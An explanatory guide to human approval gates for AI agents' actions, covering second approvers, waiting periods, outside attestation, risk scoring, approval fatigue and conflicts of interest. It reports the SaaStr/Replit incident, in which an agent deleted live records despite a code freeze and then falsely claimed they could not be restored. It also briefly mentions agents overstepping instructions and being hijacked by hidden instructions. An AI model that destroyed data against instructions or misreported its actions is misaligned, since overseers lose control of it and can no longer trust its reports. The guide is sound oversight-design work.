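# Human sign-off on AI actions: second approvers, waiting periods and outside attestation when people approve their own requests

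## What a sign-off gate is and who takes part in it

AI agents are AI systems that act through other software, for example by sending payments, publishing documents, deleting files or changing live systems. Some organisations let an agent take such an action only after a person agrees. A sign-off gate is the point at which software holds the action until a named person consents or another stated condition is met. The gate can also require a second person's consent, a delay, or a signed statement from an outside party.

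The person who approves an action is often the person who asked for it. This does little harm when the risk is that the agent misunderstood its instructions, because the person who gave them knows best what they meant. It works poorly when the request itself was wrong, or when the person who made it stands to gain.

### One held action, step by step

A hypothetical five-person firm has an AI agent with access to its bank account. The office manager tells the agent to pay the September invoices. The manager is the **requester**, the person on whose behalf the AI system proposes an action.

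The agent first prepares an exact proposal without carrying it out. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture for students who build such systems, calls this proposal an "intent". In the lecture's example, a make-up quiz for one student, the intent lists the course, the student, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions (a short code that changes if the content changes) and the conditions that must hold when the quiz goes live, such as that nobody has attempted it yet. For a payment, the intent would list the payee, account number, amount, date, a fingerprint of the invoice and the condition that the invoice is still unpaid.

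Some checks need no human. Software can test whether a proposal's fields make sense, whether the supplier exists in the firm's records and whether the agent may request payments at all. A proposal that fails any of these checks does not go on to a human approver.

The gate then holds the proposal and shows it to the **approver**, the person whose consent releases the action. In UT Austin's design, the approval is a separate record containing the proposal's fingerprint, the approver's verified identity, the time, an expiry fifteen minutes later and a single-use random number. If the amount changes from $4,800 to $48,000 after the manager has consented, the fingerprints no longer match and the approval is void. Consent to a general goal, such as "pay the invoices", does not release any action.

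Just before execution, the software checks the conditions again, because somebody may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same step in a specification for connecting agents to business software. By default, an agent's request to change data becomes a draft, which a person approves or rejects. An optional stronger version takes a fingerprint of the affected record's state and compares it with the state at execution. If the two differ, the server does not make the change, and the agent should request new approval.

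After the payment, the software writes a receipt that names the person who released the action and records what happened at the bank. The bank's data has to confirm that record, because the agent's report of what it did is not evidence. If no approver is available, the action stays on hold. Unattended programs, such as overnight jobs, have no permission prompt unless their builder writes one.

The **beneficiary** is whoever gains if the action goes ahead. Here that is the supplier, but the manager could also benefit by owning a share in the supplier or earning a bonus for closing the books on time. The **attester** is an identified party who signs a statement that they have checked a defined claim. For example, an outside bookkeeper might confirm that the invoice matches a delivery. Many held actions have no attester.

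One person can fill several of these roles, and the software may not detect this because it deals with accounts, not people. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permissions. Several people can share one principal, as when a firm's five employees use the same login. An owner with two logins counts as two principals and can satisfy a rule that requires two approving accounts without asking anyone else.

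UT Austin's opening case is a July 2025 incident that happened without such a gate. The company SaaStr was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. On the ninth day of an eleven-day build, after repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a command that wiped live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. Nothing enforced the freeze beyond the instructions themselves, one set of credentials opened both the test and the live systems, and no human saw the exact command before it ran. The person who ordered the freeze would have been enough as the only approver, because they had every reason to refuse the command if the system had shown it to them.

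### Three additions to a simple gate

A second approver is another person whose consent the gate requires, much as GitHub's review settings can block a code change until someone other than its author approves it. The second approver can notice what the first person overlooked and refuse what the first person wanted for private reasons. Both depend on who the second approver is and whether they actually review the request.

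A waiting period is a fixed delay between the request or approval of an action and its execution, during which someone can cancel it. The delay gives the requester time to reconsider and other people time to object, if the system notifies them of the pending action, but it doesn't require anyone new to judge the request. Circumstances can also change during the delay, so the final recheck matters more when the delay is long.

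Attestation brings in someone from outside the decision to sign a statement. The attester vouches only for the claim in that statement and need not approve the action as a whole. Somebody can check a claim like "This invoice matches a delivery that I inspected", whereas "This payment is appropriate" leaves open what the attester looked at.

### Four problems behind one wrong payment

Suppose the firm sends $4,800 to the wrong bank account. The agent may have misread a digit. The manager may have believed a forged letter announcing new bank details. The account may belong to the manager. Or a thief may have used the manager's login. The log could look much the same in all four cases, but each case needs different safeguards.

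The first case is an AI system's mistake. Zhu and colleagues list several kinds: an agent calls the wrong tool, supplies the wrong values, repeats a request that already went through, or follows instructions an outsider hid in a document. A requester who reads the proposal can catch many of these, but only if it shows the faulty part. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to control which documents agents may rely on, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that accepts a vendor under an outdated risk limit. An approver who saw the vendor's name and price but not the policy version would have no reason to object.

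In a case of bad judgement, the agent does what the person wanted, but the person was wrong to want it. Asking the same person again adds little beyond a pause, since they have already decided, but a colleague may see the matter differently. Administrators can also show bad judgement when they choose an agent's settings. If they give it wider permissions than it needs, that one decision affects every later request.

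A clearer display won't stop a self-interested requester, who already understands the action and wants it for that reason. The gate needs a person who does not gain from the action, and the requester must not control the gate. Zhu and colleagues say that their protocol gives no guarantee against a malicious administrator who runs the gateway. In a small firm, the person who can edit the approval rules quite likely also makes requests.

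A stolen account defeats the gate in another way, because the real approver, however honest and careful, may never see the request. Requiring approval from a second account helps if the thief does not control that one too. A delay helps if the real owner is notified of the pending action through a channel the thief does not control.

### Three forms of self-approval

Self-approval is approval by the requester or by someone who gains from the action. For example, if two founders own equal shares in a firm and one approves the other's request for a payment that enriches both, that is self-approval even though two people took part.

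In the most familiar form of sign-off gate, a user approves what their own agent proposes, as with the permission prompts in an interactive session. This is a sensible way to catch the agent's mistakes, but a weak check on the user's own. A sole trader has nobody else to ask, and the payments company Stripe has a specific rule for this case.

An engineer who approves their own deployment (the release of a software change to the live system) knows the change better than anyone, whether they wrote it by hand or with an agent. But they may well miss the same things when approving it that they missed when writing it, and they may have a deadline to meet.

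At the largest scale, the requester, approver and beneficiary are the same company. An AI developer trains a model, tests it, decides whether it is safe enough to release and earns money from the release. A second employee who has to sign off can still catch an error, but that employee also works for the company, so an independent view has to come from outside.

### Where the idea comes from

Accountants call the remedy separation (or segregation) of duties. *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development* (Anderson, 1976) mentions divided duties among the Pharaoh's scribes and describes a Roman system in which the Senate controlled public revenue and spending, the censors could order payments, and the quaestors handled the money. Outside checking developed less evenly. The English Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 provided for company auditors, but Anderson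 notes that they were not independent.

Dawson (2015), in *Internal Control/Anti-Fraud Program Design for the Small Business*, gives the modern rule that no individual or group should be able both to commit a fraud and to conceal it. Custody of assets, authorisation of transactions and record-keeping should therefore belong to different parties. This division applies fairly directly to AI actions. An agent with bank credentials has custody, the approver authorises, and the log is the record. At SaaStr, the agent had the credentials, nobody authorised the command, and the only record was the agent's own account of events.

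Internal controls have long been meant to catch mistakes as well as fraud. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) quotes a definition that American accountants adopted in 1936, which covers both protecting cash and checking clerical work. *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules*, from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, gives two reasons for having a second person review a report, which are to detect errors and to limit one person's control over the process.

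Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computing as "separation of privilege". They wrote that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise the protected information. Those three failures correspond roughly to an agent's mistake, a stolen account and a self-interested approver. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham in 1973, and they present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

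In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the accountants' practice into a formal model. They argued that military security focuses on keeping secrets, while a business mainly needs to prevent improper changes to its records. In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only through certified programs, the system divides the steps of a transaction among different people, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. That last rule comes close to forbidding engineers from approving their own deployments. A workshop met that October to respond to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

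Clark and Wilson's model left open how to divide duties in practice. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions separated duties in a sensible, well-defined way but still did not meet the model's rules. They also discuss "dynamic" separation of duty, which restricts what a person may do with an item based on what they have already done with it. Under such a rule, the office manager may approve a colleague's payment but not one that the manager requested. This is easier for a five-person firm than permanently dividing staff into those who request and those who approve.

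Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a two-person rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise, and both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) also restricts who may pair up. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls entry to a restricted zone cannot team up with someone inside it. Giving a lone person the opportunity to tamper is a violation even if they do not tamper.

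The requirement that the second person be competent also suits AI actions, since an approver who could not recognise a wrong payment would not meet it. But two people at a weapon watch each other work, whereas an approver of an AI action usually sees a summary on a screen. In missile silos, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the two keys are also too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Rule books are weak evidence of how often the second person catches a mistake.

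### The five-person firm in numbers

Some invented figures for the firm make it possible to compare one gate with another. They come from no survey or incident log.

The firm's agent makes 1,000 consequential requests a year, and 20 of them are wrong. Fifteen are wrong because the requester wanted something reasonable and the agent proposed something else. In the other five, the agent proposed what the requester wanted, but the requester should not have asked for it and did so through bad judgement or self-interest. None of the 20 came from a stolen account.

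Over 250 working days, this comes to four requests a day. A wrong one appears about every twelve or thirteen working days, and one of the requester's own about every fifty, so an approver will see long runs of requests with nothing wrong.

If requesters approve everything themselves and read every proposal perfectly, they stop all 15 of the agent's mistakes but none of the other five. Self-approval in this firm can therefore stop at most 15 of the 20, and people who read four proposals a day will stop fewer. A second person might stop some of the other five, but may know too little about the work to spot a wrong invoice number. Any safeguard that applies to every request also delays the 980 that were fine.

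## Choosing which actions need sign-off and what the approver sees

The five-person firm can avoid delaying every good request by deciding in advance which actions the agent may take freely, which it may never take and which need a person's consent. This sorting also matters for the approvers, because people who see prompts every few minutes tend to stop reading them.

### Sorting by reversibility and impact

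*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-step procedure. Software first applies deny rules, which block dangerous actions unconditionally. It then applies allow rules, which let low-risk actions run without a prompt. Any action that neither set covers goes to a person, so an action that nobody foresaw waits instead of running. Deny rules come first so that they take precedence when an action matches both sets.

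Huang and Zhou base the rules on two ratings: whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Drafting an invoice is easy to undo and does little damage, so an allow rule can cover it. Actions that are hard to undo and could do serious damage need a person's consent, or a ban if the agent never has a good reason to take them. Mixed cases take more thought. A $15 refund is hard to get back, but checking it may cost more than the occasional mistake. A wrong price on a website takes seconds to correct, but customers may already have ordered at that price.

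An action is only reversible in practice if somebody knows how to reverse it and would notice the mistake in time. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example. It describes a mode of Anthropic's agent for writing and running code in which software reviews most risky actions in the user's place. The agent may edit files inside the user's project without review, because version control (software that records every change) lets the user inspect the edits later. It may also read and search files without review, since that changes nothing. Reading can still do harm if a file holds a password or a customer's medical details, so the impact rating has to cover disclosure too.

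Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, turn such ratings into a score. Their system manages work orders for companies with several brands and shops, and gives agents 85 tools, each for one kind of operation. Each tool has a base risk of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical). The software adds a point if the action affects more than ten records, affects another brand, overwrites published content, handles more than five items in a batch or cannot be undone. It subtracts a point if the action affects exactly one record, and another if it stays within the user's own shop. A total of 2 or more requires approval.

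Twenty of the 85 tools require approval. Pan and Hou counted 23 actions whose risk the software had raised needlessly, out of 1,247 that changed data over four weeks. That count excludes dangerous actions that scored too low, which are the more serious error.

### A refund, a payout and a database deletion

Suppose the firm adopts this score and starts its refund and payment tools at medium, or 1. A refund to one customer loses a point for affecting a single record and another for staying within the firm, then gains one because nobody can take the money back. The total is 0, so the refund goes out unchecked. If the agent proposes 50 refunds at once, the single-record deduction no longer applies and the batch size adds two points, so the total is 3 and the gate holds the batch. An agent that sent the same 50 refunds one at a time would score 0 every time, so the firm should also cap the daily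 total.

Suppose the agent proposes to pay $48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. This payout also affects one record, stays within the firm and cannot be reversed, so it too scores 0. Pan and Hou designed their factors for work orders, and the factors don't include the amount of money or a new bank account, the two things that make this payout dangerous. The firm could add a point for each, which would raise the score to 2, but it would be simpler to hold every payout above a set amount and every first payment to a new account, whatever the score.

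The rule for a deletion should depend on what the agent would delete. An allow rule is enough for clearing a test copy that anyone can rebuild in ten minutes. Deleting the live customer database is never part of the firm's routine work, so a deny rule should cover it, and the agent should not hold credentials that make it possible. Other requests fall in between, such as removing the records of customers who left years ago. These have a legitimate purpose but a permanent effect, so a person should decide whether to approve them.

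*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the loss of SaaStr's data on Replit to the agent's write access to live resources. The agent's credentials mattered more in this case than the approval prompt, because without that access nobody would have needed to refuse the command.

### How often approvers stop a bad action

Most commercial agents rely on people to approve actions as they come up. Wang and colleagues found this in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined, and they write that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. So many prompts can lead to approval fatigue, the habit of consenting without reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic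 approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it would not run anything dangerous.

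The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Having these testers check whatever the classifier passed would have caught only six of its 116 misses, because they approved the other 110.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

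In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because most of the commands are probably safe. In the five-person firm, an approver who caught all 20 bad requests would still approve 98%. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a task, which is a more informative figure. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms that users care about. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

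Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used auto mode. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated each session for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a change to a local file that the user could fully undo, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database,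 and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Harmful actions rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. A gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also describe flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of serious harm in ordinary use.

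### Whether this holds for rare, weighty actions

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to support a change to the product. The software developer Simon Willison reviewed the announcement in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that automatic review works better than constant prompting, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also asks for independent confirmation of the separate finding that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded.

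The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The experiment with 1,053 testers has no reported false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on it. In the earlier tests, the false-alarm rate was 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff.

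The testers were not risking their own projects. Someone whose own customer records are at stake may read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. I don't know which effect is larger.

 

An approver at the five-person firm sees about four requests a day, so the testers' 5% catch rate after 50 prompts is a poor guide to that job. Their early-session rate of 17% is a closer match, but it is still very low, so fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses. The testers may not have expected danger, or may not have understood what the command would do.

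People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

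The group with standing rules stopped the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. The group wrote 140 rules at four per person, so it had 35 members, and 148 of the roughly 245 overreaching actions they faced went ahead. They therefore stopped about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for the people who approved each action and 54% for the AI reviewer. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Either could help explain why the people who approved each action did so much better than Anthropic's testers. In the five-person firm only one request in 50 is bad, which is closer to Anthropic's conditions.

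Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically bring more care. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, yet the group that used them approved overreaching actions at the highest rate. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions went ahead because a person then approved them. The firm should write a deny rule for any action it never wants to happen.

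Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't reliably take the same care when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts, but this link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

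Anthropic's classifier is also limited when people approve their own requests, because it mostly checks whether the user authorised an action. It can catch an agent that goes beyond its instructions, as in the firm's 15 agent mistakes, but it is much less useful against the other five. Some of its rules apply even when the user wants the action, such as a ban on sending secrets outside the company, but a payment to the manager's own account would look like an ordinary instruction.

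The evidence supports automatic checks for frequent, routine actions and human review for the few that could do lasting damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its figures don't show that people do this well, so a firm relying on these reviews should limit each approver's workload and test approvers with seeded errors (harmless fake requests that they should refuse).

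### What a request must show

An approver can only judge what is on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command is short and looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so the approver can't tell from the prompt what the command will do.

A useful request shows the action's exact parameters, the reason for it, its effect, how to undo it and when the request expires. The following invented requests from the five-person firm illustrate this.

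| | 50 refunds | Payout to a supplier | Deletion of old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | Every order number, customer and amount, with a total of $1,900 | Payee, full account number, $48,000, invoice number | Live customer database; 312 accounts closed before 2019 |
| Reason | Manager's instruction, word for word; courier's report of the lost delivery | Manager's instruction; invoice and delivery note | Manager's instruction; the firm's rule on old records |
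| Effect | $1,900 leaves the bank; 50 customers receive an email | Balance falls to $23,000; account differs from the one used for the last 14 payments | 312 customer records and 1,040 linked orders disappear |
| Way to undo | None, short of asking customers to pay again | Ask the bank to recall the money, which may fail | Restore last night's backup and re-enter today's work |
| Expiry | End of the working day | One hour | One hour, or any change to the selected records |

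An action's effect is the hardest part to show the approver, because software has to work it out before the action runs. Pan and Hou's system does this with a preview. When a user asks for a maintenance ticket at the "downtown branch", the preview shows which branch the software matched to those words, the confidence level of the match and which employee will get the job. The approver can spot a wrong branch before the request goes through.

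Comparing the state before and after an action may help people as well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without scrutiny. The survey doesn't show whether the diffs made them careful or careful people choose to read diffs.

The reason needs more caution than the other fields because the agent usually writes it, and its explanation can mislead an approver. The gate should show the requester's original words beside the reason and generate the parameters and effect from the action itself. Anthropic took a similar approach with its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's commentary. When Anthropic added the commentary and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on cases where an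 agent had overstepped. When Anthropic gave it only the proposed actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The wording should also describe each action without recommending approval, as Yan's prompts did. A large green button marked "Approve (recommended)" would signal that approval is the expected answer.

### Tying consent to one stored action

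Once someone has approved a request, the software must make sure that the same action runs. UT Austin's design does this by comparing fingerprints. Pan and Hou's system instead saves a copy of the request when the gate holds it, including the tool, the parameters and the records they refer to. After approval, the software runs the saved copy, so the agent cannot change the amount or the payee. To pay a different amount, the agent has to submit a new request.

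A saved copy can still go out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice that someone approves for payment shortly before the firm blocks the supplier. The payee and amount are unchanged, but the approver would no longer agree. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the state of the task as well as to the action's target, values and expiry. If any of these changes, the approval lapses.

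Each approval should also work only once. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, lets a reviewer approve one exact call, such as sending a particular message to a particular recipient. The software uses up that permission when it makes the call, even if the call then fails. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the first step that could have an effect, so a crash halfway through can't lead to a second payment under the same consent. An "always allow" button instead turns consent to one action into consent to every later action of that type.

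An approved action can also have effects that nobody approved. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent marks an invoice as paid, and the database automatically adds a notification that was not in the request. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the approver accepted, and cancels the whole change if the two differ. On 206 public business tasks, it let every correct action through and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers tested. They chose the faults themselves, so the result shows that the method works on known kinds of failure.

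The firm can make provisional changes in its own database but usually not at a bank. If the bank receives a payment order and its reply gets lost, the agent may assume that the payment failed and send it again. Zhang and colleagues handle this by recording the outcome as unknown and stopping all dependent work until someone establishes what happened. To prevent repeats, Pan and Hou's software derives a key from chosen details of each request. If the same key appears again within 24 hours, the software returns the earlier result without acting again. For refunds, those details should include the order number. Otherwise the software could treat a second genuine $40 refund to the same customer as a repeat.

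### When nobody answers

A gate needs one time limit on how long a request may wait for an answer and another on how long an approval stays valid. The right length depends on how quickly the facts change. A bank balance may change within the hour, while a list of accounts that closed before 2019 should stay the same for weeks.

When either limit passes, the action should not run. An approver who hasn't responded may be asleep, may never have received the request or may have read it and felt unsure, so silence doesn't show that they agreed. If actions ran without a response, the gate would protect the firm least at night and on holidays, and a requester with something to hide could submit the request then. A waiting period that begins after approval is different, because someone has already consented.

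Refusing a request can also do harm, such as a late fee or a fault that stays unrepaired overnight. For most requests the harm is small, because the requester can ask again in the morning. Pan and Hou's agent can also work on other tasks while a request is pending. Where delay could do serious damage, the firm should decide beforehand who can answer when the approver is away, or write an allow rule for a smaller step that it can reverse. For example, the rule might let the agent take a leaking web page offline but not delete it.

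Unattended agents need the same rule. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user. If it is running with no user to ask, the program ends.

Software can skip a required approval by misreading a policy decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for a vendor of agent software, proposes a policy check that returns a decision and a list of obligations, one of which can be human approval. A program that read "allow" and ignored the list would run the action at once. It is safer to treat the action as forbidden until every obligation has been met. The log should also record timeouts separately from refusals, because a long run of timeouts means that requests are going to someone who isn't there.

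## Finding out whether the approver stands to gain

An approver who would profit from the wrong decision may make it even when the request is clear. Before deciding who may release an action, the firm should work out what each possible approver stands to gain or lose.

### Four questions, in order

1. Who gains if the action goes ahead?
2. Who bears the loss if it turns out to be wrong?
3. Who sets the approver's pay or workload?
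4. Who could find out later, and how soon?

An approver can stand to gain something other than money. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) includes power and status among the personal interests that can conflict with a professional duty. An approver might also gain by avoiding embarrassment. Anyone who stands to gain should not be the only approver, even if somebody else made the request.

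How serious the conflict is depends on who bears the loss. A manager who pays herself from the firm's account takes the owner's money, while a sole owner who does the same mostly moves her own, although creditors or the tax office may have a claim on it.

Someone who gains nothing from the action may still depend on a person who does. If the office manager sets an assistant's shifts, the assistant gains nothing from the manager's expenses claim but could suffer for refusing it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes the same problem in auditing, where managers can hire and fire the auditors who check their accounts. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence of harm to audit quality is indirect. Experiments that change who pays the auditor are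 a better test of that harm.

The prospect of discovery deters people less when it is distant. Moore and colleagues argue that people who must choose between a certain loss now and a possible, larger penalty later tend to risk the penalty. A colleague who reviews all payments every Friday may therefore deter people more than an annual audit. The reviewer also needs enough authority to block an action. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had an internal group to enforce professional standards, but Andersen's leaders overruled it on the Enron account.

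### A deployment, a payout and a deletion

These three invented requests from the five-person firm show how the answers differ.

| | Deployment with a bonus | Payout to the approver | Deletion of payment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Release the new online shop by Friday, which earns the engineer $2,000 | Pay the office manager $1,200 for travel | Delete "duplicate" records, including the only internal trace of an invoice that the manager paid twice |
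| Who gains | The engineer | The manager | The manager, whose mistake disappears |
| Who bears the loss | Customers, and the colleague on call at the weekend | The owner | The owner, who never gets the money back |
| Who sets the approver's pay or workload | The owner, who offered the bonus | The owner | The owner |
| Who could find out | Customers, within hours if the shop crashes but perhaps months later if it leaks data | The owner, when the bank statement arrives | Only someone who compares the bank statement with the invoices |

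The engineer should not be the only person to approve the deployment. The owner set the Friday deadline and may also want the release too much. The colleague on call is a better choice if they understand the system, because they have no bonus at stake and would have to repair any fault. But the colleague also has a reason to refuse a good release, because refusing protects their weekend. The firm can limit this by requiring the colleague to back any refusal with a specific fault that the engineer can fix.

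A conflict of interest is a reason to send the travel claim to someone else, but it isn't evidence that the claim is fraudulent. The owner is the obvious choice to approve it, and the assistant is a poor one because the manager sets the assistant's shifts. Company law has separate rules for an owner or director who approves a deal with themselves.

The deletion is easier to miss because no money changes hands. It also removes the evidence anyone would need to discover the mistake later. The firm should keep a copy that the manager can't delete, and the approver should be someone uninvolved in the original payments. Moore and colleagues describe how such a cover-up could grow. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, then overlooks a slightly worse one to avoid admitting the earlier mistake, and by the fourth year is helping the client hide the past. They offer this as a hypothesis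 about Andersen and Enron, which they did not test.

Software can answer some of the four questions. It can compare the payee's account number with the payroll records, or check whether a deletion would remove records of the approver's own actions. It can also check whether the requester and approver are the same person, but whether it blocks self-approval can depend on the settings. Okta's *Access Request Expected Reviewer Self-Attestation Behavior* describes these settings in a product that handles employees' requests for access to systems. If an administrator assigns approval to a group, a group's owners or the requester's manager, the software won't give the task to the requester, and leaves it unassigned if nobody else qualifies. But if the administrator names a specific person as the approver, that person can approve their own requests. The firm should therefore submit a harmless test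 request from every approver's account.

This kind of check compares identities, so a colleague who shares the engineer's bonus would pass it. To catch such conflicts of interest, the firm also needs a list of its bonus schemes and of the suppliers in which its staff have an interest.

### What self-approval still catches

A manager who tells the agent to pay the September invoices can see at once if it has included one from October. But if the manager tells the agent to pay an invoice that the firm should have disputed, the proposal looks correct because it matches the instruction.

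Suppose the firm's requesters miss 40% of the agent's 15 mistakes a year and all five of their own bad requests. The number of wrong actions that go ahead is then:

15 × 0.4 + 5 = 11

Self-approval stops the other nine. The 40% is an assumption, but it is close to the miss rate of the people in Yan's experiment who approved each action. If the firm's requesters missed the agent's mistakes as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, about 18 of the 20 wrong actions would go ahead.

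Assuming that requesters miss all five of their own bad requests may be too harsh. Someone who made an honest misjudgement might notice it on a second look, and catching one would reduce the 11 to 10.

### Whether an agent and its owner count as two parties

When an agent proposes an action and its owner approves it, two parties take part, which is one possible argument for self-approval. The owner can catch some of the agent's mistakes, because the owner knows things that the agent does not. But if the owner reads only the agent's summary, the same misreading can mislead them both.

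The agent is a much weaker check on its owner. It may point out that an account number doesn't match the invoice, or that somebody has already paid. But the owner writes its instructions, sets its permissions and chooses which documents it can read. If the agent objects, the owner can rephrase the request, withhold the document that prompted the objection or use a different agent. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the owner controls both keys. The agent's objections may still help an owner who has made an honest mistake. But the agent and its owner count as one party when the check is meant to guard against the owner's self-interest, and a more capable agent would not change this as long as the owner can overrule or replace it.

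Software can be a separate check if someone other than the approver controls its rules. For example, if the firm's owner bans non-payroll payments to staff accounts and the manager cannot edit the ban, the software will block such a payment whatever the manager tells the agent. The software is then applying the owner's independent judgement.

### How a stake changes an honest person's judgement

People who gain from a decision can judge it badly without meaning to. Moore and colleagues call it "moral seduction" when professionals gradually slant their conclusions under pressures that most of them don't notice. Their 2006 paper is theoretical, and the experimental support comes from other studies.

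One of these, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In each pair of students, one played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each student privately predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for coming close. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees.

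Among the pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiff's prediction was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, although both had read the same evidence and had a reason to be accurate. Thirty-five percent of these pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, each student first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier experiments. They expected it in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune.

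The firm could copy the successful version by having requesters write down the best reason to refuse their own request before they approve it. This takes little effort, but it may not work reliably. Spamann (2024) found that law students who acted as advocates became biased towards their side after 40 minutes or less with a case, and a simple intervention did not remove the bias.

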